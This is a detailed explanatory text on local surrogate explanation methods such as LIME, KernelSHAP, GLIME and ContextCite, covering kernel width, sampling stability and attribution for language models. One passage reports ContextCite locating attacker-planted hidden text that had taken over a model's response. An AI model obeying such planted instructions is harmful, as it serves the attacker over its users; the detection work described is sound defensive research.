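Garreau and Mardaoui applied their analysis to a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the shape lies inside one patch, LIME correctly gives that patch a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. If the shape is spread over k patches, each of them gets about 1/2^(k−1) with a wide kernel, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. With five patches, each coefficient is about 1/16, and together they add up to less than a third of the output they are meant to explain.

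For an image model that is linear in the pixels, a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's slope times the difference between its value and the fill colour. This led Garreau and Mardaoui to compare LIME with *integrated gradients*, a method that averages a model's slopes along a straight path from a blank or filled-in image to the real one. They added up the integrated gradients within each patch and compared the two methods' top five patches, dividing the number that both methods picked by the number that either picked. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks trained on photographs. Random choice would score 0.05. An overlap of 0.43 means three shared patches out of five, so the methods agree only partly on large networks. They don't resemble each other for a random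 forest, because its output is flat almost everywhere, so its slopes are zero.

Text is harder to analyse because the words in LIME's samples are correlated. LIME first draws how many words to delete, so a sample that has kept one word has probably kept many. Two given words survive together in about a third of the samples, whereas independent deletion would give a quarter. The regression has to correct for this correlation. Mardaoui and Garreau's result implies that, with a wide kernel and a long text, a word's coefficient is about three times the difference between the model's average output when that word is present and its typical average output when some other word is present.

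One test used a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave those three words large coefficients, with "food" the highest, and gave the other words coefficients near zero. TF-IDF scores are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. When a classifier is linear in these scores, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the classifier's own coefficient for that word times the word's score.

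The kernel width matters for text too. In another example, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width.

### The same regression with Shapley weights

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) found the weights LIME's regression needs to guarantee that its coefficients have certain properties. With these weights, the method is called KernelSHAP, and its coefficients are Shapley values.

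Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a game. To explain a prediction, the features are the players. Let v(S) be the black box's output when only the features in a set S are known, which usually means averaging over values of the others drawn from the data. Start with no features known and add them one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. As a formula, for M features,

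$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i.

The words in the review "not good" can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it second changes it from 0.9 to 0.1. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, −0.1 and −0.8, which is −0.45. Adding "good" changes the output by +0.4 if it comes first and −0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +0.05. The two values sum to −0.4, which is the output for the full review, 0.1, minus the output for an empty one, 0.5.

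Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted regression gives the same numbers. It is LIME's regression with no penalty, so Ω = 0, and with the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

for a sample z′ that keeps |z′| of the M features. The weight is infinite when a sample keeps everything or nothing, which forces the linear model to match the black box exactly in both cases. For the review, the intercept must therefore be 0.5 and the two coefficients must add up to −0.4. Among the pairs that do, −0.45 and +0.05 come closest to the outputs for "not" and "good" alone.

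LIME's weights fall steadily as a sample loses features, whereas KernelSHAP's Shapley weights are highest for samples that keep almost all or almost none of the features. With eleven features, KernelSHAP gives a sample that keeps only one 126 times the weight of a sample that keeps five, so it is not local in LIME's sense. It also uses no bins, so each kept feature has its exact value.

Lundberg and Lee argued for these weights using three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the intercept and coefficients add up to the actual prediction. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets a coefficient of 0. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, the feature's coefficient does not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties, so LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency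 or both.

The Shapley values are unique only for a given v, which someone has to choose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) to show how much the values depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit because x₁ has not changed. When features are correlated, the Shapley values also depend on whether the unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones or conditionally on them. KernelSHAP normally draws them independently, so, like LIME, it queries the black box on unrealistic combinations of feature values.

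Other weights give other values, such as the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a feature's effect over all equally weighted subsets of the other features, rather than over all orders as the Shapley value does. Liu, Witter and colleagues showed in *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) that it is also the exact solution of a regression. LIME's image coefficients become Banzhaf values when the kernel is very wide, because LIME then gives every combination of patches the same weight. For the detector whose shape covers five patches, if the shape is lit and the fill colour is black, each patch has a Banzhaf value of 1/16 and a Shapley value of 1/5, and the Shapley values add up to the full output of 1.

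### Which question each number answers

The table shows the difference for the small models above. The coefficients are for LIME with four bins and a very wide kernel, and the Shapley values assume that A and B are unrelated in the data.

| Black box outputs 1 if | Explained input | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is in its top quartile | A in its top quartile | A: +1 | A: +0.75 |
| A is in its top quartile | A in another quartile | A: −0.33 | A: −0.25 |
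| exactly one of A and B is above its median | both above | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −0.25, B: −0.25 |
| A and B are both in their top quartiles | A in top quartile, B in bottom | A: +0.25, B: −0.08 | A: +0.09, B: −0.16 |

For the first model, LIME compares A's quartile with the other three, while the Shapley value compares it with the average over all four. For the either-or model, the two features that LIME misses get nonzero Shapley values. Learning either feature first leaves the expected output at 0.5, and then learning the other lowers it to 0, so each gets half of the drop. But the interaction can't be inferred from these values, because a model that added two separate effects could produce the same pair. In the last row, both methods give A a positive number even though changing A alone would not alter the output.

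LIME's coefficient for a patient's cholesterol measures roughly how much higher the black box's average output is when cholesterol stays in its present range than when it moves to another, with the other columns varying at random. The Shapley value is cholesterol's share of the gap between this patient's score and the average score, with every order of adding the features counted equally. Patient 22's score was about 0.19 below average, so the Shapley values of all eleven features would have to add up to about −0.19 if that same average is the baseline. LIME's weights need not add up to any particular total.

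A doctor may also want to know how the score would change if only this patient's cholesterol fell by a certain amount. Neither number gives this change in general, but querying the forest once more with the lower cholesterol value does.

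## How sampling choices change a LIME explanation

To explain Patient 22's score with LIME, an analyst has to choose how to generate samples, how many to draw, and how quickly their weight falls with distance. These settings are independent of the forest, but they can change which features top the doctor's list and sometimes whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

### Kernel width

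In the two-word review "not good", LIME gave "good" a coefficient of −0.067 when each deleted word halved a copy's weight, but +0.05 when all four copies counted equally. The black box was the same in both cases, so the kernel width alone determined whether "good" counted for or against a positive review.

Let q be the factor by which each deleted word multiplies a copy's weight, so that q = exp(−1/σ²) for a kernel width of σ. Adding "good" lowers the score by 0.3 beside "not" and raises it by 0.4 without "not". Copies that contain "not" hold a share 1/(1+q) of the weight, so the coefficient of "good" is

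$$\frac{-0.3 + 0.4\,q}{1+q}.$$

This is zero when q is 0.75, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.86.

| Kernel width σ | Weight factor q | "not" | "good" | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | −0.57 | −0.07 | 0.75 |
| 1.86 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.68 |
| very large | 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0.63 |

In the top row, each coefficient is the full review's score minus the score with that word deleted. Lin and colleagues show more generally that as the kernel width shrinks to zero, LIME turns into leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and records how the prediction changes. In the bottom row, each coefficient averages a word's effect over both contexts. Both rows are correct, but they measure different effects, and a reader who sees only the coefficients can't tell which effect they measure.

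Changing the kernel width can also change the sign of a LIME coefficient, even without interactions. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) illustrates kernel width with a function of one feature, y = x sin x + 10, whose graph rises and falls in growing waves. At x = 2π, the slope of the graph is 6.3. A straight line fitted to evenly spread points within π of that point has a slope of 1.9, and a line fitted to points within 2π has a slope of −0.5.

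In the table above, choosing the width with the highest R² would always select the narrowest kernel, because a linear model with three numbers can exactly match the three copies that still count. With a real input, a very narrow kernel leaves so few samples with any influence that the coefficients become noisy. OptiLIME therefore searches for a width that balances fit against stability. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested this approach on eight tabular datasets. Compared with ordinary linear LIME, tuning the width raised the average R² by 0.02 to 0.09 on five datasets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on two.

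There is no standard rule for choosing the kernel width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) describes a simulation in which one feature's importance depended on another feature, and LIME recovered this pattern more clearly with narrower kernels. But the simulation had a known answer, and an analyst with a real black box has nothing to compare the widths against. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) write that the best available strategy is to try several widths and check whether the explanations make sense, which they admit invites bias. This bias could be serious in a hospital, because an analyst who keeps adjusting the width until the explanation looks sensible may hide evidence that the forest relies on something medically absurd.

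A safer use of the same reruns is to report how much the explanation changes. Zhao and colleagues do this by drawing pairs of widths from a plausible range and dividing the change in the coefficients by the change in width. According to the documentation for ELI5, another package that implements LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

### Two runs, two explanations

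LIME draws its samples at random, so a second run on the same input with the same settings can give different coefficients. Knab and colleagues point out that someone who sees an explanation change cannot tell whether the instability comes from LIME or from the black box.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations of photographs vary between random seeds. They used the *Jaccard index*, the number of patches that two explanations share divided by the number that either one selects. For one photograph, they ran LIME twice with 16,384 samples, about sixteen times the default, and changed only the seed. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. They then explained 100 photographs with ten seeds each and compared the top 20 patches. With more than 2,000 samples per run, the average index was still about 0.4, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 patches.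 They cut each photograph into the same patches every time, so the differences came from the sampling alone.

They attribute the problem to the sample weights, which were practically zero for almost all the samples. They measured distance by the number of missing patches, which gives a sample with k missing patches a weight of exp(−k/σ²). At a kernel width of 0.25, this is exp(−16k). If a picture has 20 patches, LIME switches each one off with probability ½, so a typical sample is missing ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample missing a single patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and only about one sample in 50,000 is missing at most one patch.

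With weights this small, the ridge penalty, which is normally too weak to matter, dominates the fit and pulls every coefficient towards zero. The coefficients can still be ranked, but the ranking means little. Each additional missing patch divides a sample's weight by about nine million, so the one or two samples missing the fewest patches outweigh all the others combined. The R² of these explanations was close to zero. LIME became more stable when Tan, Tian and Li removed the weights, while removing only the penalty helped less.

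### A repair, and a default setting

GLIME is a family of methods built to fix this. The version closest to LIME draws samples in proportion to their weights. LIME tosses a fair coin for each patch and then discounts the samples that are missing many patches. GLIME tosses a biased coin that keeps each patch with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}},$$

and counts every sample equally. With unlimited samples and the penalty scaled to match, the two procedures give the same coefficients. With a limited number, GLIME spends none of its queries on samples that the regression would ignore.

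Tan, Tian and Li proved bounds on how many samples are enough. For d patches, LIME's bound grows exponentially, as 2^(8d), while GLIME's grows as d⁵. Both are worst-case guarantees, far above what anyone would need in practice. At a width of 0.25, GLIME's bound still contains a factor of e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷.

The table shows how well the top 20 patches agreed between runs of GLIME. The second column follows from the formula above.

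| Kernel width | Chance of removing a patch | Overlap, 128 samples | Overlap, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The strong agreement between runs in the first row is close to meaningless. If a picture has 100 patches, about 99 out of 100 runs of 1,024 samples would remove no patch at all, so every sample in those runs would be the original photograph. Those runs would agree because none of them revealed anything about the network. The other rows are informative, and they show moderate agreement.

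The diagnosis also depends on the distance measure, which most users of LIME never change. According to the LIME documentation, the image explainer uses cosine distance by default. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) describes the original code in the same way. Tan, Tian and Li state in an appendix that they set the distance to L2, the Euclidean distance, whose square is the number of missing patches. They did so because the 2016 paper recommends L2 for images.

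The difference is enormous. Garreau and Mardaoui give the default weight for a sample with a share t of its patches missing as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-t}\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

At the default width of 0.25, a sample missing one of its 20 patches has a weight of 0.995, and a sample missing ten has a weight of 0.50. Under the L2 setting, the same samples have weights of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷⁰. Interpreting a kernel width therefore requires knowing how the distance is measured. Similarly, the text explainer's default width is 25 in the code, but Mardaoui and Garreau write it as 0.25 because the code multiplies the distance by 100.

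Vanishing weights explain LIME's instability when a user switches the image explainer to L2 distance and leaves the kernel width at 0.25. They do not explain instability under the default settings for images or tables. With the table defaults, no sample's weight falls below 0.41.

Image explanations can still vary between runs at LIME's default settings. The last row of the table shows roughly how much. At a width of 5, GLIME keeps or hides each patch with nearly equal probability and weights all samples equally, which is close to what LIME does with its default weights. With 1,024 samples, about as many as LIME draws by default, two runs shared about 16 of their top 20 patches. This variation is ordinary sampling noise, and drawing more samples reduces it.

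### Other ways to steady the result

*BayLIME* replaces the ridge regression with a Bayesian one. The analyst starts with a prior, which states what the coefficients probably are and how certain that is, and then updates it with the samples. A strong prior keeps the coefficients from moving much between runs. This helps if the prior comes from good evidence, such as another explanation method, but a wrong prior will make the explanation wrong in the same way every time. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested BayLIME with a prior centred on zero that carried no real information, and found it less stable than ordinary linear LIME on all eight of their datasets. That test does not measure how well BayLIME works with a good prior.

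Zafar and Khan's DLIME is a deterministic variant of LIME. It groups the training data into clusters of similar records, finds the cluster nearest to the input being explained, and fits a linear model to the black box's outputs on the records in that cluster. The same input always gets the same explanation, so DLIME scored a perfect 1.000 for stability on every dataset in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's comparison. But this stability doesn't guarantee a good fit. DLIME's R² was only 0.26 on California Housing, a dataset of house prices, and was lower than linear LIME's on four of the eight datasets.

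S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, keeps the random sampling and uses a statistical test to decide how many samples are needed for a stable explanation. Tan, Tian and Li note that this greatly increases computing time, which matters most for slow black boxes.

On tabular data, the sampling noise is often small. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability as the cosine similarity between the coefficients from different runs, which is 1 when two explanations have the same proportions. Ordinary linear LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight datasets. This is a lenient measure, because the largest coefficients dominate it. If two coefficient vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.98, the difference between them is a fifth as long as either one, which is enough to reorder the smaller coefficients.

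They also compared each record's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours. For linear LIME the average similarity ranged from 0.65 on images of handwritten digits to 0.98 on Ames Housing, another set of house prices. Low similarity between neighbours is harder to interpret than a difference between runs, because a black box may really treat the two records differently.

These repairs don't change what the coefficients mean, and a perfectly stable explanation may still describe the black box badly. Its accuracy still depends on which inputs LIME sends to the black box and whether a linear model can fit the resulting predictions.

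### Patients who cannot exist

LIME redraws the columns of a table independently, so it produces combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose two columns are so closely related that every patient falls in the same quartile of both. Only a quarter of LIME's samples will fit this pattern. If three columns are related in this way, only one sample in 16 will.

The black box also gives outputs for these invented patients, but its training and its accuracy on real patients do little to constrain those outputs. Two models that agree on every real patient can therefore get different explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui list vulnerability to deliberate manipulation among LIME's well-known weaknesses, and someone can design a discriminatory model so that its LIME explanations look innocuous.

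Images have the same problem, since no photograph contains flat patches of average colour. The colour used to fill hidden patches also affects the explanation. Tan, Tian and Li explained the same photographs with six fills: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the patch's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average overlap between the single most important patches stayed below 0.7. They used their L2 setting throughout, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

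One response is to build the neighbourhood only from real training records, as DLIME does. However, a rare kind of patient may have few similar records, and a cluster may cover a wide range of cases. Other variants still generate artificial samples but try to make them plausible. ELI5 can draw from an estimate of the data's density, and MPS-LIME accounts for dependencies between features. GMM-LIME describes the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and draws from the explained record's cluster. For photographs, *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* replaces the cosine distance with a measure of how similar two pictures look to a person, so that samples resembling the original get more weight.

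The evidence that this raises fidelity is mixed. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's comparison, MPS-LIME had a higher R² than linear LIME on six of the eight datasets, while GMM-LIME had a lower one on seven. But they calculated fidelity on perturbed samples, so the scores are weak evidence of how well each surrogate matches the black box on real records, where a realistic neighbourhood ought to help.

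*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the samples for another reason. If Patient 22 is far from the forest's *decision boundary*, the border between inputs it assigns to different classes, nearly all nearby samples get the same class, and a surrogate can match them without showing what would change the classification. ABLE adds a little noise to the input to create starting points. From each one, it searches for a small change that flips the black box's classification, then another that flips it back. The two resulting points lie on either side of the boundary. ABLE fits a logistic regression to many such pairs.

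Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 combinations of six datasets and three kinds of neural network. It had the highest fidelity in 16 of them and ranked best for stability in 12, with four ties. They ran four versions of ABLE, one for each way of searching for the flips, which gave it more chances to come first than the other methods had. Its coefficients describe the nearest part of the boundary rather than the black box's behaviour around the patient, as LIME's do. That is useful to someone who wants to know what would change the decision, although the points on the boundary may be no more realistic than LIME's samples.

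### Surrogates that bend

A linear surrogate has one slope per feature, or one step per feature when LIME uses bins. If the black box's output curves within the neighbourhood, even the best linear fit will be poor, and better sampling can't fix that. Several recent variants therefore fit a more flexible surrogate.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) for the surrogate. MARS adds up bent lines called *hinge functions*. For example, max(0, age − 54) is zero up to age 54 and then rises by one for each additional year, so a surrogate that contains it can be flat for younger patients and slope upwards for older ones. When each hinge function involves only one feature, the surrogate is a small GAM fitted near a single input. MARS can also multiply hinge functions together to represent interactions, but this makes the result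 harder to read.

HF-LIME also draws its samples from a ball around the explained input, mostly at the distances to which LIME's kernel gives the most weight. It borrows this sampling from LEMON, an earlier variant that keeps the linear surrogate, so comparing the three methods separates the effect of sampling nearby from the effect of letting the surrogate bend. Across five datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, sampling nearby made LEMON's typical error 47% lower than LIME's on average. Letting the surrogate bend made HF-LIME's error 32% lower than LEMON's, and about 65% lower than LIME's overall.

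For random forests at LIME's default kernel width, the typical error in the predicted probability ranged from 0.19 to 0.38 for LIME, 0.07 to 0.15 for LEMON and 0.04 to 0.09 for HF-LIME. LIME's largest error was 0.985, for a neural network trained on breast-cancer data. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. For the same network, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

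These tests favour the newer methods to some extent, because Shrestha and colleagues drew the test points from the same ball that LEMON and HF-LIME learn from, while LIME draws its samples from across the whole table. But someone who reads a LIME explanation as a description of the black box near one patient assumes that it fits the black box within such a ball. Points in the ball stay closer to a real record than LIME's samples do, but they can still be unrealistic because the ball extends equally in all directions and ignores correlations between features.

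Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the linear model with a decision tree. They fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples, then convert it into a small neural network in which each split is gradual, so a patient just below a threshold gets nearly the same output as a patient just above it. Finally, they adjust the thresholds and outputs to match the black box more closely. The table shows the average R² for this *neural tree* and three other surrogates when the black box is a neural network with four hidden layers.

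| Dataset | Linear LIME | GLIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

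On California Housing, LIME's linear surrogate accounts for less than a third of the variation in the network's outputs, while the neural tree accounts for nearly all of it. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate does better than the neural tree, probably because the dataset has 80 columns and a tree of readable size can split on only a few of them, while a linear model can use them all. GLIME also uses a linear surrogate, yet it does better than linear LIME on every dataset and better than the neural tree on two, so some of LIME's low fidelity must come from its sampling rather than from using a linear surrogate.

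The neural tree is a more flexible surrogate than linear LIME, but it was less stable on every dataset. The gap was usually small. It was largest on the digits, where the tree's stability was 0.82 and linear LIME's was 0.98. A tree is also harder to read. A doctor can read five weights at a glance but has to follow a tree branch by branch, and because the splits are gradual, a patient partly belongs to several branches. Flexibility matters more when the black box is more complex. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained networks with three or more hidden layers, linear LIME's R² often dropped below 0.2.

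### Tests with known answers

R² measures how closely a surrogate matches the black box's outputs. When features are correlated, a surrogate can match those outputs closely while using different features from the black box, so a high R² does not show that the explanation identifies the right features. Checking the features requires a black box whose workings are known.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations include the words a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. They then hid the models' inner workings from LIME and counted how many of the words each model used appeared in the explanations. The explanations included over 90% of them for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

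This result rules out gross failure, but the test was easy. A logistic regression is already close to the linear form that LIME fits, and the decision trees were small. The features were the presence or absence of words, so LIME's deletions changed exactly what the models responded to. Recall measures the share of true features found, not whether their weights have the right size or sign. Because the models used so few words, LIME mostly had to separate those words from the ones the models never used.

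It is harder to separate features that matter for this input from features that matter only for others. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, built three artificial models for this purpose. The simplest takes six unrelated features and outputs

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

For an input with a positive x₆, a good explanation should rank x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, which have no effect on the output unless x₆ changes sign. Amoukou and Brunel left x₆ out of the scoring and checked how many of the two relevant features were among an explanation's top two. Picking two of the other five features at random would find 40% of the relevant ones on average. LIME found 53%, and on the two more complicated models it found 43% and 44%. Shapley values did no better, finding 41%, 30% and 44% on the same three models.

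LIME's default settings for tabular data would make this failure almost inevitable. About half of the perturbed samples have a negative x₆, and in those the output depends on x₁ and x₂. The kernel barely reduces their influence. With six columns, samples in which x₆ is still positive receive only about 52% of the total weight. As a result, if x₁ and x₃ lie in the same quartile, the coefficient of x₃ is only about 8% larger than that of x₁, and a slightly more extreme value of x₁ is enough to reverse the order.

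Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, explains regions instead of points. It trains one model with all the features and then, for each feature, another model without it. For every record, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature, then groups the records for which the same features matter. A record's explanation is the average importance of each feature across the record's group. R-LOCO found 97%, 86% and 67% of the relevant features in the three models. It needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it also works when nobody can query the black box.

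The comparison favors R-LOCO because all three artificial models consist of separate regions, the structure it is designed to find. R-LOCO can still fail on such a model. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, leaving out either feature increases the squared error equally in both regions, and R-LOCO cannot distinguish the regions unless it also records the direction of the errors. Its scores also have no sign, so a doctor would learn that cholesterol matters for patients like the one being treated, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

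Real datasets have no list of true features, so Amoukou and Brunel set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. On a diabetes dataset, predictions worsened most when R-LOCO's top features were zeroed. On California Housing, the same was true for the first three features, but after that R-LOCO's features had a slightly smaller effect than those of another regional method. Setting a column to zero is a crude perturbation, however, and can create records as unrealistic as the ones LIME generates.

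## Local surrogates for language models

LIME needs one number from the black box for each perturbed sample, such as the probability that a review is positive. A language model instead generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its answers to two versions of a prompt can differ in wording, length and meaning. Before fitting a local surrogate, an analyst has to decide which number to explain and which pieces of the prompt to remove.

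### Turning an answer into a number

The usual solution is to hold the answer fixed. The model generates an answer to the full prompt once, and the analyst then computes the probability of that answer under each altered prompt. Each query takes a single pass because the model generates no new text.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, so researchers work with logarithms. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.12 and a log-probability of −2.1. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability per token, which is −0.105 in this example. For a fixed answer, averaging changes only the scale of the score. When the answer is a single word, either "True" or "False", the score can be the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

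All of these scores require access to the model's token probabilities. If a provider returns only text, the analyst can have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. This adds noise, because many language models choose tokens partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt.

The pieces to remove can be words, sentences or whole retrieved documents. Smaller pieces locate the evidence more precisely, but there are more of them and they depend on each other more. Every perturbed sample requires running the language model, so explaining one answer with LIME's default settings would take 5,000 runs.

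### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, brought this number down to 32. Their method explains answers to a question that comes with a *context*, such as a set of news articles. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d sentences, and choose the answer, or the part of it, to explain.
2. Make n copies of the context, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
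3. For each copy, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a Lasso regression that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present.
5. Report each sentence's coefficient as its score.

The surrogate is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d,$$

where v_j is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if not. ContextCite is close to LIME with an infinitely wide kernel, because every copy counts equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP's weights and found that the resulting scores identified less influential sentences.

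In one example, a 70-billion-parameter model had to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, and the sentence listing Wilson's collaborators scored 5.17. The scores are on the log-odds scale, so 7.96 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2,900.

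ContextCite used 32 copies of a 98-sentence context about Antarctica to estimate a coefficient for each sentence, although an ordinary regression could not determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations. This works when the answer depends on only a few sentences, because the number of copies needed then grows with the number of relevant sentences and only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

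To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They used two small language models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, because leave-one-out measures exactly that effect. However, it needs a query for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences.

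A large fall in probability means that the original wording has become unlikely, but the model may still give the same answer in different words. Planted instructions make a stricter test because the cause is known. ContextCite ranked an attacker's hidden text first in 90 of the 91 cases where that text, placed in the context, had taken over an 8-billion-parameter model's response.

The scores measure how much each sentence influenced the answer, not whether it supports the answer. A sentence that states the answer can score near zero because the model could produce the answer from training alone, and a sentence can score highly even if the answer misrepresents it. Someone checking whether an answer is true still has to read the high-scoring sentences.

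Repetition causes a different problem. If several sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, deleting one doesn't change the output. A linear fit gives each sentence a small coefficient, as LIME did with the image patches that shared a shape, and the Lasso penalty may reduce these coefficients to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few altered contexts to test the surrogate's predictions, which would expose this failure.

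Even 32 runs can be too many for a large model. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation that leave-one-out requires, for example by substituting a smaller language model, but the smaller the substitute, the less its scores agree with those of the model being explained.

### Adding interactions

Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word weights can be positive for both "never" and "fails", but deleting only "never" turns the praise into a complaint. In the two-word review "not good", the effect of one word also depends on the other, and the review is short enough to show how their method, SPEX, represents an interaction.

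SPEX writes the output as a sum over sets of words:

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

S is the set of words kept in a copy. For each set of words T, the formula adds the coefficient F(T) if the copy keeps an even number of the words in T and subtracts it if the number is odd. For "not good", the four outputs of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 give coefficients of 0.475 for the empty set, 0.225 for "not", −0.025 for "good" and −0.175 for the pair. The formula then gives the full review a score of 0.475 − 0.225 + 0.025 − 0.175 = 0.1, which equals the model's output.

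Multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives −0.45 and +0.05, the same weights that LIME produces with a very wide kernel. The linear model with these weights had an R² of 0.63, and the pair term accounts for the remaining 0.37.

A prompt of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, so SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It removes words in a pattern that sums the coefficients in groups, most of which should contain at most one large coefficient. Then it repeats the queries with certain words switched between kept and removed. A large coefficient changes sign whenever its set contains an odd number of the switched words. The sequence of signs identifies the set, as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line.

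The table shows R² on randomly altered prompts, with the same number of queries for each method. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic using information in a paragraph.

| Input | Length | Queries | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
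| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

The perfect score in the first row is not very impressive, because a 14-word review has only 16,384 possible copies, fewer than SPEX's budget, and an analyst could try them all. Kernel SHAP's negative scores mean that always predicting the average output would have done better. However, the test puts Shapley values at a disadvantage because it uses copies that lack about half their words, and Kernel SHAP gives those copies little weight.

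Regressions that include every pair or triple of sentences can match SPEX on short inputs. On HotpotQA contexts of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression that included all triples scored 0.72, and SPEX scored 0.67. But the number of triples grows with the cube of the input length, and Kang and colleagues could not run these regressions on the longer inputs.

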